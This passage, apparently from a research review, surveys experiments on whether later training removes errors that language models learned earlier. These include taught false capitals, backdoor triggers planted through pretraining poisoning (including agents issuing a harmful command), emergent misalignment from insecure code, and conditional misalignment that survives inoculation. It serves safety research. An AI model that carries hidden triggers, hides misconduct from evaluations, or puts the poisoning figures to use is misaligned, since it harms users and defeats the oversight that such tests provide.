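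### Matched training on true and false capitals

Tian and Rizoiu compare the two remedies most directly, using their capital-guessing game. Further training can change a model even when all of it is true, so they paired each model trained on false statements with a control trained on true ones. They trained both from the same starting model, on the same number of statements in the same order, but where one training set gave Berlin as the capital of France, the other gave Paris. For some models, they also trained a second control with a different random seed to measure how far two controls differ by chance.

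In the game, the model answers seven yes-or-no questions about groups of four cities. Each of the eight cities has a code of seven yes-or-no values, and a fixed rule picks the city whose code is closest to the model's answers. Any two codes differ in four places, so for Berlin to beat Paris, the model must favour Berlin on at least three of the four questions that separate them, or on two if a tie-break also favours Berlin. The training data contained no examples of the game.

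Across the eight models, games ended on the false capital 1.7–14.4 percentage points more often after false training than after truthful training. Overall accuracy fell by more, 3.3–26.4 points. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy dropped from 88.1% to 61.7%, but choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points. In most of the additional mistakes, the game ended on a third city. This can happen when some answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, because the mixture may be closer to a third city's code than to either of theirs.

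On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, a nine-billion-parameter model scored 77.4% before this training, 73.0% after reading that Spain's capital is Beijing, and 73.3% after reading that it is Madrid. Nearly all of the 4.4-point loss therefore came from the additional training, though without the truthful twin for comparison it would have looked like damage from the falsehood.

### Training without the false statements

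Tian and Rizoiu next tested further training on clean data, using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had been trained on 1,000 false statements about each of 11 countries alongside 465 true ones. They trained it for 2,048 more steps on geography statements that left these countries out. The false capitals did not fade. Over three runs, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165, with an increase in every run. The added geography training may have made the model more likely to begin its answers with whichever city it ranked first.

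Another measure, which compares the probabilities of the two capitals directly, shows at most a very slow recovery. The model gave the true capital the higher probability in 9 of 165 comparisons after 512 steps and in 14 after 2,048. When the researchers instead trained it on the true capitals, it did so in all 165 after 512 steps.

The clean data consisted of only 120 statements repeated many times, but a smaller test with fresh text gave little sign that more varied text would work better. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had each learned 12 false capitals. After 128,000 tokens of fresh text, they still gave 11 and 12 of them, respectively, when asked for a sentence about each country. After truthful correction of the same length, both models wrote 12 correct sentences. After 512,000 further tokens that did not mention the countries, neither corrected model gave a false capital on any of 48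 factual questions. The researchers ran this test once per model.

These results are compatible with the fading that Chang and colleagues observed. They trained their models on each invented fact at most ten times, whereas the Qwen model was trained three times on 1,000 false statements per country. On a logarithmic forgetting curve, a lesson learned that strongly could survive far more clean training than the model received here.

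### Teaching the true capitals

Training a model on true statements restores its direct answer about a fact, but can fail to restore how it uses that fact. In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced the true statements about 11 countries with false ones. The false capitals formed a cycle, so each country received the capital of another country in the set. They then trained the models on the true statements for 2,048 steps, and did the same with otherwise identical models that had never been trained on the false ones.

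| | Corrected after false training | Corrected after truthful training |
|---|---|---|
| Game accuracy before correction | 81.1–93.5% | Above 80% |
| Game accuracy after correction | 10.8% | 88.4% |

The corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4–100% of direct comparisons, so they would have passed a test of the fact alone. But they played the game no better than chance, which is 12.5% with eight cities. Before the correction, the same models had played well despite having learned false capitals.

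On 696 of 825 boards, the model preferred the true capital in all five wordings of the direct question and still lost the game. Only 25 boards ended on the false capital. The model's answers to the group questions had become almost unrelated to the truth. It answered "true" on 50.1% of the questions where that was right and on 49.0% of those where it was wrong. Even when Paris and Berlin were in the same group, so that either belief led to the same answer, it was right only 39.1% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the corrected twins.

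The toy model suggests one possible reason why the same correction hurt one set of models but not the other. A true example changes the weights in proportion to the probability of the false answer. A model that already gives the right capital therefore hardly changes, while a falsely trained one takes large steps that alter weights it also needs for other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu did not test this explanation. To check whether further training alone caused the damage, they trained both sets of models for equally long without the target countries. Relative to that training, correction lowered the game accuracy of the falsely trained models by 27.3 to 72.4 points more than that of their twins.

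The harm was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them. Correction then brought both sets of models to a 98.8% preference for the true capital. The falsely trained models' game accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.7%, and they did not consistently do worse than their twins. This case is probably closer to ordinary practice, since a large corpus that contains a falsehood about a well-known fact usually contains the truth too. But the two experiments also differed in other ways, so the true statements may not explain the whole difference.

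Even in the milder case, the correction outweighed the falsehoods without removing them, judging by a comparison with twin models that had never read them. The true capital's typical lead over the false one was 4.5–5.1 units of log probability in the corrected models and 12.9–16.8 in their twins. This fits the toy model, in which the push towards the truth weakens once the truth is ahead. When the researchers told the models to use the false capital in the game, the corrected models did so on 125 of 165 boards and their twins on 72.

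The evidence for the near-total collapse in the game comes from one small model and three runs, each with its own set of 11 countries. The researchers had planned to test nine combinations of three models and three kinds of fact, but in six of them the truthful models could not play well enough for the test to begin. In two others, some of the truthful models lost the ability to play after correction, so the failures of their falsely trained counterparts are weak evidence about the effect of falsehoods. Llama was especially fragile. In another task that required it to answer "A" or "B", a version trained only on true statements repeated a passage from its training text in response to all 768 questions. Such failures suggest that narrow, repetitive training can damage a model's abilities, even when it is meant as a correction.

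### The number fades and the story stays

Falsehoods on the web are usually more complicated than a wrong capital. Tian and Rizoiu studied Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested 183 arsonists in New South Wales during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts got both the number and the accusation wrong. According to the police, 183 people had faced some kind of legal action, and officers had charged 24 of them over fires they allegedly lit on purpose.

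The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text, with three runs of each. The false posts made up only 1.76% of the training text. The researchers then prompted the models for summaries and briefings about the fires. Of the 36 answers from the models trained on the false posts, 15 asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with three from the models trained on corrected posts and one from those trained on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183. Others gave 13 or 133, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

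A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately. Passages describing arson arrests led to false claims of arrests in 58.3% of answers when the number was 24 and 66.7% when it was 183. Passages describing charges led to none with either number, so the false story came from the wording and did not require the false number.

The false number, 183, also faded during training. A quarter of the way through, the models gave it in 22 of 48 replies about how many people had been charged, but by the end they gave it in three. Most of the early replies of 183 had changed to 133. The researchers used each reply to decide whether the count exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The correct answer to both is no. Wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96 as replies of 183 became rarer.

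This fading happened during the original training run, so it doesn't show what a later clean stage would do. The false posts also didn't cause all of the wrong decisions. Models trained on neutral text also ended with 68 wrong decisions out of 96, often because they guessed 133. Training on the corrected posts reduced this to 48, but none of the final models gave the true number, 24. A few truthful passages were evidently enough to improve the story, but not to teach the models the figure.

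### How deeply models hold taught falsehoods

The capital experiments mostly used short, repetitive statements. Synthetic document fine-tuning, the method behind the cake-baking models of Slocum and colleagues, is more thorough. The researchers started with a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model then proposed types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, wrote many examples of each, and revised them for consistency. They trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

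Models usually learned the false claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents (about one to five million tokens), and less plausible claims needed more. Stating the claim directly and consistently helped. The apparent authority of the people and institutions in the documents made almost no difference, contrary to what earlier work had suggested.

With the total held at 40,000 documents, using more types of document hardly changed the models' answers to direct questions, but it made them much better at using the claim in tasks that depended on it indirectly. This may help explain why the false capitals, which the models learned from repeated one-line statements, had so little influence on the guessing game.

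Once a model had learned a plausible false claim, its older knowledge did little to correct it. When the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and asked them to answer from common sense, belief in the false claims fell only slightly. A 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, trained in the same way, kept its false beliefs even when the researchers had it think for longer and look for contradictions.

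The researchers also examined the models with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the taught claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false, except for the most absurd claims. A stricter kind of probe, trained to separate taught falsehoods from genuine and taught truths, still identified most of the falsehoods but failed on the most plausible ones, which were invented versions of recent events. Even when a probe identifies a falsehood, this does not prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may be detecting other traces of the training documents.

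Falsehoods stated in the prompt are easier to undo than those learned in training. When Slocum and colleagues stated the claims in the prompt instead of training on them, the models used them in related tasks but often gave them up under challenge. Editing the weights directly also produced shallow beliefs. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports on a method that combines prompting and training, in which 200 to 500 training documents per fact teach a model to adopt whatever facts appear in a marked part of its prompt. The resulting beliefs were stronger than those from a plain prompt, but they gave way under repeated objections more easily than beliefs from training on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

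Tian and Rizoiu corrected their models by training them on repeated statements of the true capitals. This restored the models' ability to name the right capital more reliably than their ability to use that fact. Varied documents that present Paris as the seat of the French parliament, the place to find an embassy and the end of a rail journey might help models use the corrected fact, but neither team tested this.

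## Does ordinary post-training remove what pretraining put in?

Developers rarely know which errors a model learned in pretraining, so they can't target each one. It would therefore help if post-training, which nearly every model meant for the public goes through, also removed older errors through its clean examples, comparisons and rewards. In the experiments so far, post-training has mostly left an error in place unless it happened to train against the same behaviour.

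### Planted errors that survived

Much of this evidence comes from planted triggers, because experimenters know what they planted and can test for it after every stage. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned an Anthropic Claude model to misbehave when given a cue, and found that the misbehaviour could survive standard safety training, particularly in larger models. They planted it after pretraining, so their experiment did not test what happens to errors learned from the pretraining data.

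*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested whether post-training removes unwanted behaviours learned in pretraining, using models of 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. Each model was pretrained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which taught one of four such behaviours, and then went through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation on clean data. Producing gibberish, repeating the private text in a prompt, and complying with harmful requests each needed a trigger. The fourth behaviour, making biased comparisons of products or facts, such as claiming that California is larger than Texas, did not.

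All but one of these behaviours left a measurable difference between the finished models and models that had never read the bad text. The trigger for gibberish worked on up to 100% of prompts, and it still worked when only 0.001% of the pretraining tokens were bad. The false comparisons also survived, and after both stages a 7-billion-parameter model still ranked Texas below California in area. The exception was compliance with harmful requests, which left no measurable difference in the safety scores. The researchers could not measure most of the behaviours properly before post-training, because they had planted them as conversations, which a base model handles poorly. Their results therefore show what survived, but not how much post-training had weakened it.

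Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, measured the effect after each stage. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% bad text. Clean supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning then turned the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. The planted lesson was to issue one particular harmful command when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a kind of text that can occur in ordinary requests, and the other was a rare string of symbols. The figures give the share of prompts on which a model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts:

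| Model and stage | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, after supervised fine-tuning | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| 4 billion, after preference optimisation | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| 4 billion, after reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |
| 1.7 billion, after reinforcement learning | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 0.6 billion, after reinforcement learning | 13.1% | 2.1% |

Counting 32 attempts makes the effect look stronger than it would in a single conversation, since a model that issued the command on about 8% of individual attempts could score 93%. But the comparison between stages is still informative and shows almost no decline. The effect was larger in larger models, although all three models are tiny by current standards.

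Before supervised fine-tuning, the scores were low. The base models rarely showed the wrong lesson because they had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. They showed it more often once fine-tuning had taught them the format. A developer who tested only the base model could have concluded that it had learned nothing harmful.

Ordinary tests would not have helped much either. Without the trigger, the models issued the harmful command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a model with clean pretraining. Reinforcement learning probably changed so little because the harmful command was so rare without the trigger, and a scorer can only penalise responses that the model produces.

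The lesson did not always survive to the end of the pipeline. When Hu and colleagues presented it in another form in the pretraining text, the final score for the ordinary trigger was 3.2% instead of 92.7%. The share of bad text also mattered. In single runs with the rare trigger, the final score was 20.0% when 0.1% of the text was bad, 0.8% at 0.01%, and 1.4% at 0.0005%. The order of the last two is probably chance, and the 20.0% is about twice the average in the table, so individual runs vary widely. The pipeline had no midtraining, a stage of selected, high-quality text, and nobody yet knows whether adding one would weaken such a lesson.

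### Why more clean data may not dilute an error

The proportion of bad data in a training set can be a misleading measure of its effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. In every model, 250 bad documents were enough to plant a trigger that made the model produce gibberish, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

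The toy model suggests why, since only examples *about the French capital* affect its answer. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so the model learns how to respond to it only from the 250 bad ones.

Real models share weights between subjects, however, and clean training did eventually weaken the triggers. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues taught Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued pretraining it on clean text. The trigger's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, much as invented facts faded in the experiments of Chang and colleagues. Even among models whose triggers worked almost every time at the start of clean training, the speed of the decline depended on how the bad text had been distributed.

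Clean pretraining also made the error harder to discover by accident. At first, phrases that merely resembled the trigger sometimes made the model switch to German. Further training soon stopped this, but the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly.

Fine-tuning can remove an error more completely if it goes on long enough. At the start of fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. After 100,000 clean examples, the trigger had almost stopped working. But the model learned this behavior during fine-tuning rather than pretraining, and the researchers did not test whether the triggers they planted during pretraining would survive a realistic post-training pipeline.

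### Post-training weakens what it trains against

The arithmetic of a training step helps to explain which errors fade. Let z be the log odds of a bad response to a given prompt. A small training step on some other example, G, changes z by approximately

change in z ≈ −η × (gradient of z) · (gradient of the loss on G)

The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding the results. If the examples depend on different weights, the sum is close to zero and the error stays as it was. If changes that would strengthen the error would also raise the loss on G, the sum is positive and the error weakens. So training on G can weaken a response to a trigger that G doesn't contain, if it trains against the same behaviour through some of the same weights.

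The experiments broadly fit this pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their German-switching models on German questions with English answers, which discouraged the behaviour in general. After 2,000 examples, the trigger had almost no effect in the Pythia model. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that had learned the trigger in fine-tuning, the effect dropped below 30% after at most 100 examples. Zhang and colleagues' post-training data included many safe answers to harmful requests, and post-training overwrote only one behaviour, compliance with such requests. Those answers didn't specifically discourage the models from producing gibberish or repeating what they had learned about Texas.

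Preference optimisation removed a planted lesson in one study but not in another. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes models of three sizes that learned during supervised fine-tuning to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Clean preference optimisation then deactivated the trigger, and a scorer gave similar marks to responses with and without it. Hu and colleagues used safety comparisons from the same collection, but their planted lesson survived almost unchanged. It was a computer command, which has little to do with choosing between chat answers.

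The form of preference optimisation in these experiments may also help against hidden errors, because its loss depends on how far the model has moved from its starting point towards the better answers and away from the worse ones. At the start the model has not moved, so every comparison pushes with equal strength, even when the model already prefers the better answer. In supervised fine-tuning, the push fades once the model gives the desired answer, which leaves little pressure on a trigger in a model that otherwise behaves well. No experiment here isolates this difference, and the experiments that disagree also differ in model size, the stage at which the error entered and the type of misbehaviour.

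A trigger may still affect a model after it stops producing the original behaviour. After Zhang and colleagues' models stopped complying with harmful requests, the trigger still changed their answers drastically and often made them incoherent. The safety classifier did not count these answers as harmful, so its scores missed this effect. The researchers suggest that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer. If so, a more capable model could respond differently to the same training.

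### Fine-tuning as a thin layer

Fine-tuning may leave such remnants because it changes very little of what a model learned in pretraining. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, argue that fine-tuning usually adds a small transformation, which they call a wrapper, on top of abilities that remain intact. They tested this mainly in small networks that processed strings of letters, where they knew exactly which abilities pretraining had taught.

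In one task, a network learned to count how often the letter *a* appeared in a string, and fine-tuning then taught it to count *b* instead. In the fine-tuning data, *b* always appeared once more than *a*, so the network could get every answer right by counting the *a*s and adding one. It soon stopped giving correct counts of *a*, and a test of its answers would have suggested that it had lost the old ability. But when the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, it could count *a* again and got worse at counting *b*. Probes could also read the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned network's internal activity.

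The result depended on the learning rate, which developers usually set much lower in fine-tuning than in pretraining. The old ability remained easy to recover after fine-tuning at a hundredth of the pretraining rate, but was sometimes altered more deeply at a tenth of the pretraining rate. Fine-tuning's changes are thus shallow partly because the learning rate is low, which also protects useful abilities.

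Jain and colleagues also trained small language models to write children's stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to leave the twists out. After one form of this fine-tuning, 12% of the stories still had a twist, the same share as for a model that had never seen twists in pretraining. The researchers then trained the models to write twists. After 30 steps, 44% or 56% of the fine-tuned models' stories had one, depending on the learning rate of the earlier fine-tuning, compared with 31% for the model that had not seen twists in pretraining. Nearly all these percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each was calculated from few stories, but the models' losses showed the same difference.

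If post-training works this way on a false fact, a chatbot that says "Paris" may still retain the wrong answer, "Berlin". The letter-counting experiments don't prove that it would, because they tested abilities that the networks had learned from many examples, whereas a network may have learned a false fact from only a few documents.

### A pull back towards pretraining

A related theory predicts that models tend to return to what pretraining taught them. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this tendency elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer one stretches less. In the comparison, a larger dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring. When further training disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size:

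size of dataset × loss of fit ≈ the same for every dataset

If pretraining used a trillion tokens and post-training a billion, a small disturbance to the model would damage its fit to the post-training data about 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The mathematical result behind this estimate assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which the researchers have not verified in real corpora.

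Researchers tested one part of the theory by fine-tuning Llama models on a dataset split into three equal parts and saving a version after each. They then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones, and earlier versions on the answers of later ones. Across three models and three datasets, the loss was always lower when later versions were trained on earlier answers. The gap ranged from almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721) to substantial (0.2268 against 0.3229). This is consistent with a pull towards the base model, though the earlier versions' answers may also have been easier to predict.

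In another test, models learned to give safe answers, or to write positive film reviews, from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. The researchers then fine-tuned them on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite behaviour. The models trained on the most examples in the first stage started out better but deteriorated faster, before levelling off. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) interprets the drop as the effect of a restoring force that grows with the distance from the base model, and extends the idea to individual training examples. But the fine-tuning examples taught the opposite behaviour directly, so the drop cannot be entirely due to a pull from pretraining.

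On both accounts, an error that post-training has covered up could return when someone later fine-tunes the model for an unrelated purpose. They are less useful for predicting which errors will return. Elasticity is a comparison between whole datasets, and nearly all of the pretraining data is clean, so the size of the corpus alone can't explain why a lesson from 250 documents would last.

### When the model already has the right answer

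Leaving what a model learned in pretraining largely intact can also help, because a base model sometimes contains correct information that its answers don't use. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. In one task, the models judged statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers didn't reflect this. Post-training corrected those answers. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already judged the negated statements perfectly.

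Laubrock distinguishes what a model represents from how it uses that representation to answer. To locate the repair, he copied internal activity from one version of a model into another at chosen points in the prompt. By the middle layers, the repair was in the activity at the words after the statement, where the model prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models he examined this way. The repair therefore extended beyond the network's last few layers.

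This kind of repair works only if the model already represents the correct answer. Slocum and colleagues taught models false claims and found that probes usually classified those claims as true, so post-training would have had no right answer to bring out. The same would apply to a model that had read only that Berlin is the capital of France, but if it had also read that the capital is Paris, it might represent that fact well enough for post-training to help.

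Post-training can also make the readout worse. Laubrock asked the same models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two groups well, but the models' answers did not, and the models often rated human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. On average, post-training made the answers even less accurate. In two models with published versions from each stage, accuracy fell during supervised fine-tuning.

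To test whether the training data caused such changes, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with and without about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. The extra examples improved its answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries. But what they taught about news did not hold for short chat messages, where they reversed its answers, so that it tended to take human messages for AI and AI messages for human.

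## Can training on good examples undo bad conduct?

Bad demonstrations can do wider damage than the false facts and planted triggers in the earlier experiments, which mostly affected one kind of answer. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure computer code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad conduct after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. A second round of fine-tuning on good examples seems to reverse it quickly, so emergent misalignment is a useful test of a separate correction stage.

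### From insecure code to general misconduct

Betley and colleagues trained models on about 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report the effect on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The model gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice, deception or extremist views, to 20% of questions unrelated to code, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" The rate was 65% when the experimenters reworked the questions to resemble programming tasks.

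Two control datasets help explain the effect. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other contained equally insecure code, but the users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the models misbehave on the ordinary questions, so insecure code was not enough by itself. Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference lay in what the answers implied about the assistant, since someone who quietly hands over insecure code probably means harm unless it was requested for something like a class.

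Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They then looked for its cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. From 2.1 million features, they picked out those that became more active after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened them. The most influential one normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misconduct in the fine-tuned models.

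Strengthening this feature, with no other change to the model, also lowered the loss on the bad advice. This suggests why a narrow lesson affects the model's other behavior. The model already learned to imitate unpleasant characters in pretraining, and making such a character more active is an easy way to fit the bad examples, but it also brings out the character's other habits.

### Recovery after a few hundred examples

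If one internal feature drives much of the misconduct, training on good examples from almost any subject should reduce the misconduct by weakening that feature. Wang and colleagues tested this on a GPT-4o model that had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code. After 35 training steps on secure code, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, which was a single ambiguous reply. After 35 steps on good health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned. At four examples per step, 35 steps use 140 examples, but the researchers report 120 in one place and 200 in another.

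The recovery was less complete on other measures. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misconduct declined, but some had not returned to normal after 180 steps. The "toxic persona" feature also became less active, but after training on health advice it stayed above its original level. The model corrected with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples of the original task may undo the bad training more effectively, while good examples of other tasks mainly suppress the spread of misconduct to other subjects.

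Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested how much the choice of good examples matters. They crossed three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advising, tutoring, critiquing and summarising) to make 12 datasets, each with a good and a bad answer to every prompt. They fine-tuned a model on each dataset's bad answers, then tried to correct each of the 12 resulting models with each dataset's good answers. Most of the good datasets brought misaligned answers close to zero, whichever dataset caused the problem. These results are averages over 240 test prompts from 29 subject areas, so they could hide misconduct that appears only in rare contexts.

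The misconduct had spread less evenly than the correction did. It was usually strongest when a test prompt called for the same task as the bad examples, while a shared subject mattered less. The correction may have spread more evenly because the models behaved well before the bad training, so the good examples only had to restore conduct the models had already learned.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question how much such quick recoveries mean. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model recovered within about 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice hardly affected it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, retraining the corrected model on risky advice made it misaligned again.

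According to the paper's abstract, rapid realignment largely disappears with this control. The reported results better support the narrower conclusion that the correction only seemed to protect the model against further bad training. The study covers one model and mainly one dataset, but it shows that counting examples can mislead, because forty long answers give a model much more text to learn from than forty short ones.

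### Misconduct that needs a cue

Most tests of recovery use everyday questions, but Dubiński and colleagues tested for conditional misalignment, in which a corrected model still misbehaves when a question resembles the bad training data. They suggest that fine-tuning lowers the loss in two ways, by changing the model's general behaviour and by linking new behaviour to features of the training context, such as a code template. Training on good conversations counteracts the general change but may leave these unintended links in place, much as training on clean documents can fail to remove a deliberately planted trigger.

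In their first experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. But it gave them in 4.3% of replies about making money quickly in the maritime industry and in 8.7% of replies to someone who felt bored on a fishing trip. GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers more often to the maritime questions and sometimes to the ordinary ones.

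In the next experiments, they combined the original insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Some models trained on a mixture of the two. Others trained on the insecure code first and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 good conversations. The researchers asked the usual questions with and without a system prompt (instructions that a developer places before a conversation) that told the model to format its answer as a piece of Python text. The table gives the share of misaligned answers:

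| Model and training | Without coding prompt | With coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, mix with 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, mix with 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, mix with 20% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, mix with 90% insecure code | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good examples | About 0–0.1% | 0.41% |

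Mixing in good conversations hid the misconduct much more than it reduced it. Even models trained on 90% insecure code looked almost normal in the standard test. With the coding prompt, cutting the insecure share from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's misconduct rate by less than three percentage points, and some misconduct remained when only 5% of the examples were insecure. Other programming cues also triggered misconduct, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. On some questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code.

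Training on good examples afterwards left far less misalignment. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of the retrained models' answers were still misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each of eight questions from each of three training runs, so about ten of 2,400 answers were misaligned, mostly on two of the questions.

The gap between 22.3% and 0.41% seems to favour a separate correction stage, but differences in the amount of good and bad data could explain some of it. The corrected models trained on about 6,000 insecure answers and then on up to 10,000 good ones, and no mixed model trained on the same examples in shuffled order. Order could plausibly matter too. In a mixture, insecure code keeps appearing until the end, so training keeps reinforcing different behaviour in code and conversation, whereas nothing in a later stage of good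 conversations reinforces the bad behaviour.

The researchers also knew which cue to try because they had chosen the bad data. A developer who doesn't know that a dataset contains insecure code would have little reason to ask the model about gender roles in a Python template.

### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is meant to stop misconduct from spreading while the model is still learning from bad examples. Developers give every bad example an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. Tan and colleagues (2025) added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." to examples of insecure code.

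This might work because, as in the toy model of the French capital, a training example pushes the model less when its answer is already likely. Suppose we treat an answer as a single choice, and a model would write insecure code 1% of the time under ordinary instructions and 60% under instructions to be malicious. The push from an insecure example is then proportional to 0.99 under ordinary instructions and 0.4 under malicious ones. The malicious instruction also explains the bad answer, so training is less likely to change how the model behaves without it. The control dataset in which users asked for insecure code probably worked similarly, although the wording of those requests varied.

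Anthropic has used inoculation in training its Claude models to counter the effects of faulty rewards. But Dubiński and colleagues found that the method can leave conditional misalignment, which appears only in certain contexts. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code that users had asked for gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the researchers placed the questions in a classroom setting similar to the one in the training data, the rate averaged 7.1%. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

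GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt also misbehaved under some harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." Across the prompts tested, up to 31% of answers were misaligned. The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on versions trained on secure code.

The triggers can be hard to predict. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions required an unusual answer format, which became a trigger for the persona. A model trained without inoculation gave Hitler's name in 31% of replies when asked for its own name in that format. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." When tested without the prompt,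 seven gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of replies.

With the prompt present, however, the successfully inoculated models gave Hitler's name almost every time, much more often than models without inoculation. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also led them to give the name in a substantial share of replies. The models had evidently tied the persona to the prompt's wording as well as its meaning. Results varied widely between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt produced a much narrower trigger, so these figures don't show what inoculation usually does.

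Training a model on its own answers sometimes reduced the problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. When tested with that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% of the time if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. When trained on its own answers, it also showed no measurable misconduct under similar or opposite prompts. The same approach helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

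Training on answers that include written reasoning may help too, perhaps because the reasoning states a harmless purpose for each wrong answer. With this training, DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. It still fell to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept the final answers, so the reasoning explains only part of the improvement.

### When good data strengthens a trigger

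Adding good data can even create a trigger that the bad data alone would not. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) call this *Homeopathic Learning*, after the belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. In one experiment, every training set contained 970 examples. The bad examples paired an inoculation prompt with an answer that exploited a task's stated marking criterion. The good examples paired an ordinary assistant prompt with the original model's own answer to a similar task.

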